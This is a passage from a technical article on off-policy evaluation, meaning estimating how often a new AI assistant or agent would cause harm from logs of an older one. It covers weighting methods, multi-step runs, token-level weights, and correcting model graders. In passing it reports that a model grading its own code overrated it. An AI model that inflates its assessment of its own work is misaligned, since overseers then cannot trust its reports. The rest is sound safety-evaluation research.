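where p(e | x, π) is the probability that policy π produces an action with that feature. The estimate is again the weighted average of the outcomes. Saito and Joachims illustrate this with three actions, one of which the old policy never takes. Ordinary weights reach 4 and can't account for the missing action at all. When the actions share features, the old policy produces every feature at least sometimes, and the largest weight is 1.5.

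Weighting by an action's recorded features gives an unbiased estimate if the action affects the outcome only through those features. Suppose two replies to risky requests both count as "partial instructions", but one leads to harm 2% of the time and the other 8%. The old policy used them equally often, and the new policy would always use the more harmful reply. The feature is equally common under both policies, so its weight is 1 and the estimated harm rate is 5% instead of 8%. The bias grows as actions that share a feature differ more in harm and as the two policies differ more in how often they use them.

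More detailed features reduce this bias, but they bring back large weights. In one simulation with 20 features, Saito and Joachims got the most accurate estimate by leaving out four. The feature-based method's advantage over IPS grew with the number of actions. IPS had 1.4 times its mean squared error with 10 actions and 12 times with 5,000. The results on real data were more modest. On 100,000 records from a fashion retailer with 240 items, the method beat IPS in about 80% of trials when an algorithm selected the features, and did about the same as IPS otherwise.

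Analysts don't always start with good features. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes them from the internal layers of a model trained to predict the outcome. In safety work, however, a model trained on few harmful replies may not represent what makes them harmful.

Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues, in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, go further and weight the outcome itself. Their weight is the probability of the outcome under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. It also equals the average ordinary weight of records with that outcome:

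w(y) = p(y | π) / p(y | π₀) = E[w | y]

If actions had no effect on the outcome, all these weights would be 1 and the estimate would be a plain average, while IPS would add needless noise. Taufiq and colleagues prove that if the weights are known, the estimate's variance is never higher than that of IPS, or than that of the feature-based method when that method's assumption holds. The old policy must still have some chance of taking every action the new one would take.

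In practice the analyst has to estimate the outcome weights by regressing the ordinary weights on the outcome, and with a yes-or-no outcome this improves little on IPS. In the running example, the 276 harmful records have an average weight of 3.91, so the estimate is 276 × 3.91 / 100,000, or 1.08%, which is the IPS calculation in a different order. To improve on IPS, the analyst needs a second log to estimate the average weight from, or an outcome with many values, such as a severity score.

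Off-policy evaluation still can't estimate the value of actions that have no logged outcomes and no informative features. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods can't evaluate new actions when the log has no outcomes for them. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that when there are many actions, a logging policy may cover only a small fraction of them.

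### Choosing an estimator

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded propensities, few actions, no trusted outcome model | IPS with harm coded as 1, or self-normalised IPS | A few heavily weighted records dominate |
| Recorded propensities and a usable outcome model | Doubly robust | Fitting the model to the records that correct it |
| Estimated propensities | Doubly robust | Both the model and the propensities are wrong |
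| A few extreme weights | Doubly robust with clipped or smoothed weights, reported beside the unclipped result | Understated harm |
| Many actions with informative features | Feature-based weights | A missing feature that affects harm |
| No overlap for some requests | Direct method for those requests, reported separately | The result there depends entirely on the model |

Clipping does less harm in a doubly robust estimator than on its own, because the outcome model supplies part of what the cap removes. With weights capped at 3 and the wrong 2% model, the running example gives 0.84%, compared with 0.68% for clipped IPS. In the experiments by Metelli and colleagues, doubly robust estimators with smoothed weights beat the standard version. A switch estimator, which uses the outcome model wherever the weight is too large, also beat it.

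These results give no reason to expect one method to be best everywhere, and Dudík and colleagues say that none of their three always has the smallest bias. A developer should therefore choose the method before seeing the estimates, to avoid picking whichever one makes the new assistant look safest. If IPS gives 1.08% and the direct method gives 0.48%, the gap is a reason to investigate, because at least one of the assumptions behind them must be wrong.

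### Estimating the worst cases

An average can hide the difference between many small harms and a few grave ones. Suppose reviewers score the severity of the 276 harms in the running example, giving a score of 10 to the 20 gravest, all from risky requests, and a score of 1 to the rest. With the usual weights, we estimate that the new policy would cause 100 grave harms and 980 minor ones per 100,000 requests, an average severity of 0.0198 per request. A policy that caused 1,980 minor harms and no grave ones would have the same average.

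Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome among a chosen share of the worst cases, distinguishes the two policies. For the worst 1% of requests, CVaR is (100 × 10 + 900 × 1) / 1,000 = 1.9 under the new policy and 1 under the policy with only minor harms. An unweighted estimate from the log would be 0.46, which is correct for the old policy but far too low for the new one.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, set out the general method. They first estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under the target policy, then calculate any measure they want from it, including the mean, variance and CVaR. The estimated share of outcomes at or below t is

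F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ 1{yᵢ ≤ t}

where 1{ } is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This share can exceed 1 because the weights don't average exactly 1, so they either cap it at 1 or self-normalise. A doubly robust version replaces the outcome model with a model of the full distribution. Its estimate can also be negative or fall as t rises, which no real distribution does, so they replace each value with the highest one so far and then limit the result to between 0 and 1.

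For rare harms, it is better to estimate the share of outcomes above t directly, by weighting the records with yᵢ > t. Subtracting F̂(t) from 1 has the same coding problem as plain IPS. In the log with 4,060 answered risky requests, subtraction would give an estimate of 0.795% instead of 1.095% for the share of requests that lead to any harm.

Tail estimates also need more data than averages. The figure of 100 grave harms comes from 20 records and has a standard error of about 22. Huang and colleagues prove error bounds that cover many risk measures at once, but the bound for CVaR grows as the share of worst cases shrinks. In this example, their tighter IPS bound for the worst 1% allows an error of 26 at 95% confidence, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

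A good outcome model can reduce the number of records needed. On one of their datasets, the doubly robust version needed about a tenth as many records as IPS to estimate the distribution equally accurately. On another, where the model was poor, the doubly robust version did worse than IPS until the log grew. On that dataset, the direct method estimated the distribution fairly well overall but gave poor risk measures, because it can be inaccurate in the parts of the distribution that determine them.

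No weighting can recover a kind of harm that never occurred in the log. If one risky answer in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the 4,000 risky answers in the log would probably include no catastrophes, and IPS would estimate the rate as zero, even though answering all 20,000 risky requests would cause two catastrophes on average.

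## Estimating over conversations and agent runs with many steps

In a conversation, each reply affects what the user asks next. Similarly, an agent's actions change the files, web pages and messages it sees later. A new policy would therefore choose different actions from the logged policy and also face different contexts. Single-decision estimators correct only for the difference in actions.

Suppose each of the 20,000 risky requests in the running example opens a conversation. If the assistant answers, half the users ask a follow-up question, and answering the follow-up causes harm in 10% of cases. If the assistant declines, the conversation ends. The logging policy answers 20% of opening requests and 20% of follow-ups.

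| | Opening requests | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the logging policy | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered by the logging policy | 4,000 | 400 |
| Harms in the log | 200 | 40 |
| Received by a policy that answers everything | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms under that policy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An analyst who treats every turn as a separate decision will give each of the 240 harms a weight of 5 and estimate 1,200 harms instead of 2,000. The estimate is correct for opening requests but too low for follow-ups, at 200 instead of 1,000, because this method leaves out the fivefold increase in follow-ups under the new policy.

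### How the weights multiply

Call a whole conversation or agent task a run, with steps 1 to T. The context xₜ contains everything the policy could see at step t, including the run so far. The probability of a run's contexts and actions under policy π is

p(x₁) π(a₁ | x₁) p(x₂ | x₁, a₁) π(a₂ | x₂) ⋯ π(a_T | x_T)

The p terms describe how users and the environment respond, which is the same under both policies. They cancel when we divide the run's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy, leaving the product of the step weights:

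W_T = w₁ × w₂ × ⋯ × w_T, where wₜ = π(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ)

If the value is now the average total harm per run, the simplest estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Wᵢ,T Σₜ yᵢ,ₜ

In the example, a conversation with an answered follow-up has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, so the 40 follow-up harms count as 1,000. The analyst doesn't need to know how users behave, but every step must have overlap and no hidden confounder.

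However, products of weights quickly become very uneven. For example, an agent might either carry on or check with its user at each step. If the logging policy chooses each option half the time, and the target policy carries on 70% of the time and checks 30% of the time, the step weights are 1.4 and 0.6. Their mean square is (1.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = 1.16, and each further step multiplies the mean square of the product by 1.16. The last column of the table gives the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. This is roughly the number of unweighted runs that would be as informative as the weighted log.

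| Steps | Mean squared weight | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.4 | 86,200 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 29 | 22,700 |
| 20 | 19 | 840 | 5,100 |
| 50 | 1,670 | 20 million | 60 |
| 100 | 2.8 million | 4 × 10¹⁴ | Less than 1 |

In 50 steps, the target policy carries on 35 times on average, but only about 330 of the 100,000 logged runs would contain at least that many. A typical logged run has a weight of 0.013. A run in which the agent carried on 40 times has a weight of about 4,200, and the log would contain roughly one. The effective sample size calculated from a real log of this kind would typically be too high, around 200 instead of 60, because the runs with the largest weights are too rare to appear.

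*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this growth the curse of horizon. The growth depends on the number of steps at which the policies differ, since a step where they behave identically has a weight of 1. If they differed at only 5 of the 50 steps, the log would have an effective sample size of about 47,600 runs. A developer who changes only how an agent handles payments can therefore get a much more precise estimate from the same log than one who replaces the whole model.

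### Weighting each outcome by the steps before it

What an agent does at step 40 can't affect a harm at step 3. Per-decision weighting uses this fact by giving each outcome only the weights up to its own step:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ Wᵢ,ₜ yᵢ,ₜ

The estimate is still unbiased because, given everything up to step t, the product of the later weights averages 1. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) credits the method to a 2000 paper by Precup, Sutton and Singh.

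In the example, 200 harms came from opening requests. Whole-run weighting gives a weight of 5 to the 100 with no follow-up, 25 to the 20 with an answered follow-up, and zero to the 80 with a declined one. The weighted total is 1,000, with a standard error of about 120. Per-decision weighting gives all 200 a weight of 5, which produces the same total with a standard error of about 70. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a self-normalised version of per-decision weighting that divides each weight by the average weight at that step.

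The gain from per-decision weighting disappears when the harms come late. If reviewers label only the finished conversation as harmful or not, the single outcome comes at step T, so per-decision weighting is the same as whole-run weighting.

### The sequential doubly robust estimator

Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome is the harm now plus the estimated harm from the rest of the run. Let Q(x, a) be the average total harm from this step onwards if the assistant takes action a and then follows the target policy. The analyst fits a model Q̂ and averages it over the target policy's actions to get V̂(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Q̂(x, a). The estimate then works backwards from the end of each run, where it is zero:

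V̂ᴰᴿₜ = V̂(xₜ) + wₜ (yₜ + V̂ᴰᴿₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ))

Suppose the model correctly predicts 5% harm from answering an opening request but only 4% from answering a follow-up, where the truth is 10%. For an answered opening request, Q̂ is 5% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%, so the model alone predicts 1,400 harms. The correction has two stages:

- Follow-ups: the model predicts 80 harms if the assistant answers all 2,000. It predicted 16 for the 400 answered ones, and the log has 40. The 24 extra harms have a weight of 5, so the corrected total is 80 + 120 = 200.
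- Opening requests: the 4,000 answered ones led to 200 harms directly and a corrected 200 through follow-ups, against a prediction of 280. The 120 extra have a weight of 5, which adds 600 to the 1,400 and gives the true total of 2,000.

Jiang and Li tested the doubly robust method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, using 5,000 runs of 100 steps in which the logging policy chose randomly among three actions. The method was more accurate than per-decision weighting in all four comparisons. They also used it as a safety check, replacing the old policy only if a candidate's estimated value was still higher after subtracting a multiple of the standard error. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, a smaller multiple led to worse choices. With 5,000 runs, the doubly robust check was at least as safe as one based on weights alone.

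However, a good model doesn't remove the curse of horizon. Jiang and Li prove a limit for runs in which the context is the full history and the outcome comes at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimate from n runs is at least

(1/n) Σₜ E[W²ₜ₋₁ Var(V(xₜ) | earlier steps)]

where the sum runs from the opening context to the final outcome. The sequential doubly robust estimator reaches this limit if Q̂ is perfect, but the squared products are still there. If chance alone decided whether the 50-step agent's run ended in harm, the limit would be 1,670 times the variance of a single outcome, divided by n. Even with a perfect model, 100,000 logged runs would be worth only 60 runs of the target policy.

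*Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) shows that exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, as long as the policies keep differing and the outcomes stay uncertain. It helps to assume the Markov property, meaning that the current context contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

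### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation uses no weights or propensities. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether a policy learned from a log would stay within safety limits. The analyst starts with any guess Q₀ and repeatedly fits a new model to the targets

yₜ + γ Σₐ π(a | xₜ₊₁) Qₖ₋₁(xₜ₊₁, a)

Each regression target is the logged harm at this step plus γ times the previous model's prediction for the target policy at the next step. The discount γ is slightly below 1 in long or endless runs, so that later harms count less, and can be 1 in short ones. In the conversation example, one round of fitting gives 10% harm for answering a follow-up. The next round gives 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 10% for answering an opening request, or 2,000 harms in all.

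Le and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent had to avoid holes, and on a car-racing game with images as contexts. On the grid, the method did about as well as doubly robust estimators. In the racing game, with about 1,500 runs, it was much more accurate than both per-decision weighting and doubly robust estimators.

Fitted Q evaluation relies on the Markov property, on a log that covers the contexts the target policy would reach, and on a model flexible enough to fit the targets at every round. Small fitting errors can add up over the rounds. Le and colleagues bound the total error by a multiple of the fitting error that includes the factor √γ / (1 − γ)^1.5. This factor is 350 when γ = 0.98, which corresponds to looking about 50 steps ahead. The bound describes the worst case, but they also note that the error from an unsuitable model can't be estimated in general.

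Their example of failure is a "combination lock", a process that reaches a certain state only after one exact sequence of actions. Some attacks on agents have this structure. If an attack succeeds only when the agent makes a particular choice at each of 20 steps, a logging policy that makes each choice half the time will complete the attack about once in a million runs. A log of 100,000 runs would probably contain no examples of the harm for the model to learn from.

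### Ratios of state visits

Different sequences of actions can lead to the same situation. An agent fixing a program might make the same three edits in any order, and what happens next depends only on the resulting code. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the product of past weights with a ratio of visits, r(x) = d_π(x) / d_π₀(x), where d is the share of steps that a policy spends in context x. The average harm per step is then

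V(π) = E[r(x) w(x, a) y]

where E averages over the logged steps and w is the weight of the current action alone.

In their example, one policy usually moves clockwise around a ring of states and the other usually moves anticlockwise. Over a long run, both visit every state equally often, so r is 1 everywhere. If r were also 1 everywhere for the agent that carries on or checks with its user, the mean squared weight would be 1.16 at any run length, and the 100,000 runs would be worth about 86,000 even at step 50.

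The log doesn't contain the target policy's visits, so the analyst has to infer the ratio from how contexts follow one another. In a run that continues indefinitely, the correct ratio satisfies

r(x′) = E[r(x) w(x, a) | the next context is x′]

In other words, the ratio for a context is the weighted average of the ratios for the contexts that led to it. Liu and colleagues search for a function r that keeps this equation as close to true as possible, using a second function to find contexts where the equation fails. In a simulated taxi task with 2,000 states, their estimates were almost as accurate as those from running the target policy itself. Their estimates improved as runs got longer, whereas those from product weights got worse.

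Kallus and Uehara combine visit ratios with a Q model. Their estimator is consistent if either part is right, and their bound on its variance grows with the square of the run length instead of exponentially. In *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), a later paper on runs of unlimited length, they also assume that the environment's rules stay constant, in which case even a single long run can be enough. If the rules change over time, evaluating long runs is feasible only when the two policies are similar.

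Conversations fit these assumptions poorly. If the context is the full conversation so far, it can be reached in only one way, and Kallus and Uehara point out that the visit ratio then equals the product of the weights. The ratio therefore helps only if the analyst replaces the history with a summary, such as the topic and how much detail the assistant has given, and the summary must keep everything that affects later harm. Suppose half of the follow-ups come after a detailed opening answer and lead to harm 18% of the time when answered, while the rest come after a vague one and lead to harm 2% of the time. A summary that records only that a message is a follow-up would give the average rate, 10%. If the new policy always gave detailed opening answers, 10,000 answered follow-ups would cause 1,800 harms, but the estimate would be 1,000.

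### A deployed health coach

Applied work often avoids products of weights by evaluating one turn at a time. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a language-model assistant that discussed people's data from wearable devices. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 responses. The researchers compared policies for choosing, in each turn, which tool to use, if any (web search, running code or email), and whether to reply concisely or in detail.

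The system had not recorded its propensities, so Ozolcer and Bae fitted a model to predict each decision. The predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for style. If the assistant used a tool 30% of the time in some context and the model predicted 46%, each record of tool use would have about two-thirds of its correct weight. The product of ten such weights would be less than 2% of the correct figure.

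They therefore weighted each turn separately, given the conversation so far, and didn't claim to estimate the value of whole conversations. This is the shortcut that gave 1,200 harms instead of 2,000 in the example above. It could matter here too, since the assistant used tools in 70% of responses between turns 5 and 10 but only 26% from turn 15 onwards. If a policy had always used tools, the late turns would probably have differed from those in the log.

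Of the four policies tested, always using a tool scored highest on a combined measure of satisfaction, tool success and engagement, at 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using one. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). The result also depends on the measure's weights, which are higher on tool success for users with high health literacy and on satisfaction for those with low literacy. Without those weights, always using a tool scored lowest of the four on tool success and engagement, and slightly below never using one on satisfaction.

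The effect also differed greatly between users, which the average does not show. The table gives the estimated effect of always using a tool instead of never using one, with satisfaction measured in standard deviations.

| Health literacy | Confidence in own abilities | Tool success and engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
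| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Users with low literacy and high confidence did worse on both measures, and satisfaction fell in three of the four groups. The study had only seven users across the four groups, so at least one group had a single person, and these figures are weak evidence about such users in general. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and narrow, and recommend always reporting results by group. The same advice applies to harm rates, because a new assistant could lower the overall rate while raising it for children or people in crisis.

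### Replacing the weights with a simulator

An analyst can also train a simulator of the environment on the log and let the new agent act inside it, instead of reweighting old runs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* does this with a diffusion model, which produces an output by gradually removing noise. The simulator represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of 64 numbers. The agent reads these numbers through an adapter and chooses an action, and the simulator then generates the next observation. Other parts of the simulator predict the reward and when the run ends. The estimate is the average reward over many simulated runs.

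The tests covered question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping, all in text, with logs of 256 to 744 runs. The researchers created policies of varying quality by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They then measured how well each method ranked these policies, using a rank correlation that is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse. The simulator averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, against 0.48 for self-normalised weights, 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation and −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator.

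The rival methods were at a disadvantage. Weights for whole runs spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, and the logged agents always chose their most probable text, so there was little real overlap. The fitted Q baseline assumed that the agent would take the action with the highest estimated Q-value, because the agent's probabilities for all actions were unavailable. Five of the six comparisons also ranked only five policies each, and one of these had a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.

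The estimated scores themselves were far from the truth:

| Task | Agent alone: true | Agent alone: estimated | Random actions: true | Random actions: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| Science experiments | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| Household tasks (later agent) | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| Online shopping | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

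Random actions never completed a household task in the real environment but scored 0.778 in the simulator. This may be partly because training repeated each successful run five times. A developer might use such a simulator to decide which of several agents to test first, but not to show that an agent's harm rate is below a limit.

The method also steers simulated observations towards ones that would make the new agent's later actions more probable. This is questionable because a website's response to a click doesn't depend on which agent clicked. The paper argues that with a perfect simulator, steering gives exactly the runs the new agent would produce. But its formula multiplies by the new agent's probabilities without dividing by the old agent's. For example, if the old agent chose two actions 80% and 20% of the time in a single-step run, and the new agent chooses each half the time, the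 formula gives 80% and 20% again rather than 50% each. Steering still improved the rankings. Without it, the correlation for online shopping fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

A simulator removes the need for propensities and products of weights, and it can generate as many runs as the analyst wants, but its estimates have a bias that more simulated runs won't reduce. If each simulated step has an independent 2% chance of an error that matters, only 36% of 50-step runs will be free of such errors. A good fit to the log is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* found no consistent relationship between the simulator's prediction errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates. The paper suggests using the simulator to rank agents, then doing a small number of real runs with the best ones or those that are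 hardest to tell apart. For safety work, those real runs should take place in a sandbox, particularly if the new agent might do something the logged agents never did, such as deleting a customer's files, because the simulator has no data on what happens afterward.

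## Estimating when the action is a generated text

The running example has treated "answer" as a single action. But two assistants that both answer a request will write different texts, and the harm depends on what the text contains. To reweight the old model's answers, an analyst has to treat each complete text as a separate action.

### Why the weights collapse

Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so is the importance weight of a logged text with T tokens:

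w = r₁ × r₂ × ⋯ × r_T, where rₜ = π(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) / π₀(aₜ | x, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

This is the same kind of product as for a run with many steps, but even a short answer has hundreds of tokens.

A simple model shows how fast the weights become uneven. Suppose that, in texts from the old model, the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The ratios must average 1, so the logarithms have a mean of −σ²/2. The average squared ratio is then exp(σ²), and multiplying over T tokens gives

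E[w²] = exp(σ²T)

The effective sample size, as a share of the logged interactions, is 1 / E[w²] = exp(−σ²T). With σ = 0.1, the two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability they assign to each token, and the share is exp(−0.01T).

| Tokens in each answer | Share of the log that remains | What 4,000 answers are worth | Median weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 1,470 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 27 | 0.08 |
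| 1,000 | 0.005% | Less than 1 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | Less than 1 | 0.00005 |

The running example has 4,000 answers to risky requests. At 500 tokens each, they provide as much information as 27 answers from the new model would, and only one or two of those 27 would be harmful. At that length, σ would have to be below 0.04 for the effective sample size to be half of the log.

Real token ratios are neither normal nor independent. Both models assign probabilities near 1 to most tokens and very different probabilities to a few. This matters less than one might expect, because the share depends roughly on the total variance of log w, whether that variance comes from 500 small differences or five large ones.

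*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured the collapse on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The old policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The last column gives the share of logged responses that are typical of the target policy, meaning that their average improbability per token is within the range of 90% of the target policy's own responses.

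| Target policy | Effective sample size | Logged responses typical of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, new random seed | 26.2% | 79.6% |
| Same model, different system prompt | 0.6% | 49.4% |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful policy | 0.4% | 25.6% |

Estimates from self-normalised weights ranked pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Smoothing the weights raised every effective sample size above 80%, but raised accuracy only to 47%. An effective sample size of 95% means that the weights are nearly equal, so the estimate is close to the unweighted average of the log, whichever policy is being evaluated. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on the log alone when fewer than 70% of its responses are typical of the target policy.

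### Missing and mismatched probabilities

The first row of that table should read 100%, because a model compared with itself has a weight of 1 for every text. Landesberg and Narayan suspect the probabilities were wrong, for example because the numbers vary between calls or the interface split the text into tokens differently when scoring it.

An outside evaluator often can't get the probabilities. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that requesting them from GPT-5 models usually fails with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, a user could get them with reasoning switched off, but not when requiring a fixed output format. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its OpenAI-compatible interface listed the `logprobs` setting as ignored. Even an interface that returns probabilities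 for its own model's output may not return them for text that another model wrote, and weighting requires those.

When a model produces hidden reasoning before its answer, the probability of the visible answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it, and that sum has too many terms to compute. An analyst who has the logged reasoning can compute a single importance weight for the reasoning and the answer together, but this may add thousands of per-token ratios to the product.

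A developer with full access to both models still faces rounding differences between programs. Developers usually generate text with one program, built for speed, and train on it with another. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares two such programs running the same 8-billion-parameter model. At one point in a sentence, the generating program produced the word "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. In tests with a smaller model, the average difference was small, but the log probabilities of some tokens differed by nearly 1.0, enough for a single token to change a text's weight by a factor of 2.7. The rounding differs because the programs add numbers in different orders, and the order can change with the number of requests processed together. The paper's remedy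 is to use the same code in both programs and keep the order of the additions constant, which makes the probabilities identical but slows generation.

The disagreement is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to other sub-networks and change its probability a lot. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the ratio between the two programs' probabilities as

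k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

where p is the training program's probability for the token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds. A given ε changes the ratio a lot for an unlikely token but hardly at all for a nearly certain one. In one trained model of this kind, the average of k² was at least 22.9 per token, mostly because of rare extreme cases. The corresponding figure in the simple model above, where the two models really are different, is 1.01.

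Yu and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token and the developer chooses λ, so the cap is tighter for tokens the model is sure of. They designed the cap for training. In evaluation, it would cause the same kind of bias as other caps on weights. It is better to avoid the mismatch by recording the old model's probabilities as it generates the text and computing the new model's probabilities with the software that will run it in deployment.

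### An earlier approach: logged human preferences

The weights are easier to control if the policy chooses from a short list of texts instead of writing its own. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), one of the first studies of off-policy evaluation for language models, takes this approach. For each prompt, the old policy picks and ranks K of L possible responses, and a person then ranks the same K by preference. A policy's value is the probability that its top response is also the person's favourite.

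Three of their estimators are versions of the direct method, IPS and the doubly robust estimator for ranked lists, with a model of people's preferences as the outcome model. They also noticed that a person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list but not on their order. This led to an estimator they call SetIPS:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ν(Sᵢ) / ν₀(Sᵢ)] π(aᵢ* | Sᵢ)

Here ν(S) and ν₀(S) are the probabilities that the new and old policies pick the set S in any order, a* is the person's favourite, and π(a* | S) is the probability that the new policy ranks a* first, given S. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the person prefers A. The old policy ranks A first 80% of the time and the new policy 50% of the time. Ordinary IPS gives a record the value 0.625 if the old policy ranked A first and zero otherwise, which averages 0.5. SetIPS gives 0.5 every time, because both policies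 always pick the same set. SetDR, a doubly robust version, adds a preference model.

Bhargava and colleagues tested the estimators on 500 prompts with seven responses each, using Microsoft's Phi-3 as the old policy and mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3 as the new ones. SetIPS was the most accurate when people ranked more than two responses, and ordinary IPS was the least accurate throughout. With two responses, the direct method did well because most true values were near 0.5 and a constant guess was almost right.

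These estimators can't evaluate a new model that writes a text outside the list. The value they estimate is also relative to the list, so a policy that agrees with people about the best response gets a perfect score even if every response is dangerous. A high score is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### Grading fresh responses

A developer can have the new model respond to logged requests and send the responses to a grader, instead of reweighting old texts. This estimates how often a human reviewer would call a response harmful, rather than how often harm follows. Judging the responses takes the most effort. A language model can grade them with little human effort but makes mistakes, and human labels may exist only for the old model's responses.

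Suppose the new assistant answers all 20,000 risky requests in the running example, and half of its answers are detailed. Of the old assistant's 4,000 answers, 80% were brief and 20% were detailed. Reviewers labelled all of them and judged 2.5% of the brief answers and 15% of the detailed ones harmful, again a total of 200 harmful answers. If the same rates hold for the new assistant, 8.75% of its answers are harmful. The grader gives brief answers an average score of 2% and detailed ones 9%, so it underestimates how often answers are harmful, especially detailed ones.

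Several methods start from the grader's average for the new answers and add a correction based on the old ones:

V̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(z̃ⱼ) + Σᵢ ωᵢ (gᵢ − ĝ(zᵢ))

Each z is a request paired with its response. The N new pairs are z̃ⱼ, and the n labelled old pairs are zᵢ. The grader's score is ĝ, and the human label is g. The methods differ only in ωᵢ, the weight they give to the grader's error on each old response.

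| Method | Weight ωᵢ | Correction, in points | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0 | 0 | 5.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1/n | 1.6 | 7.1% |
| Doubly robust, with accurate weights | wᵢ/n | 3.25 | 8.75% |
| OTROPE, if it tells brief from detailed answers | Share of new responses matched to response i | 3.25 | 8.75% |

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, assumes that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same source. If they don't, its bias is the difference between the grader's average errors on the two sets, here 1.65 points. A variant, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader. At one extreme it ignores the grader and returns the old assistant's rate, 5%. At the other it matches ordinary prediction-powered inference and gives 7.1%. Intermediate settings give estimates between these two, all further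 from the truth than 7.1%.

The doubly robust estimator removes the bias if it can weight detailed answers by 2.5 and brief ones by 0.625. But with weights for whole texts, the correction is usually close to zero. Xiang and colleagues prove that when the average weight in the log is nearly always close to zero, the estimate usually keeps nearly all of the grader's error and occasionally jumps to a very different value. In the simple model with 2,000-token answers, the estimate would usually be only a little above 5.5%.

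### Does the grader's error carry over?

Landesberg and Narayan also tested fresh responses. They used a cheap model as the grader and GPT-5, in place of people, as the source of correct scores. They fitted a curve from the grader's scores to the correct ones on some of the old policy's responses, allowing for length because graders tend to favour long responses. They then applied the curve to the new policies' responses. The corrected scores put 94% of pairs of policies in the right order, compared with 91% for the uncorrected scores. The correction improved the confidence intervals more. The uncorrected grader's 95% intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. Adding weighted data from the log did not improve the ranking.

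To check whether the curve still holds for a new policy, Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting 50 to 200 correct labels for its responses and testing whether the average remaining error is zero. Three of their four target policies passed. The fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, failed because the corrected grader overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that a model grading its own code overrated the code.

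A test of this size has too little power when harms are rare. In the example, the prediction-powered estimate is 1.65 points too low, but a test with 200 labelled answers from the new assistant would detect the error only about 13% of the time. Labels on the new assistant's answers are more useful in the correction term, where they make the estimate unbiased. With 2,000 such labels, the standard error would be about 0.6 points.

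### OTROPE

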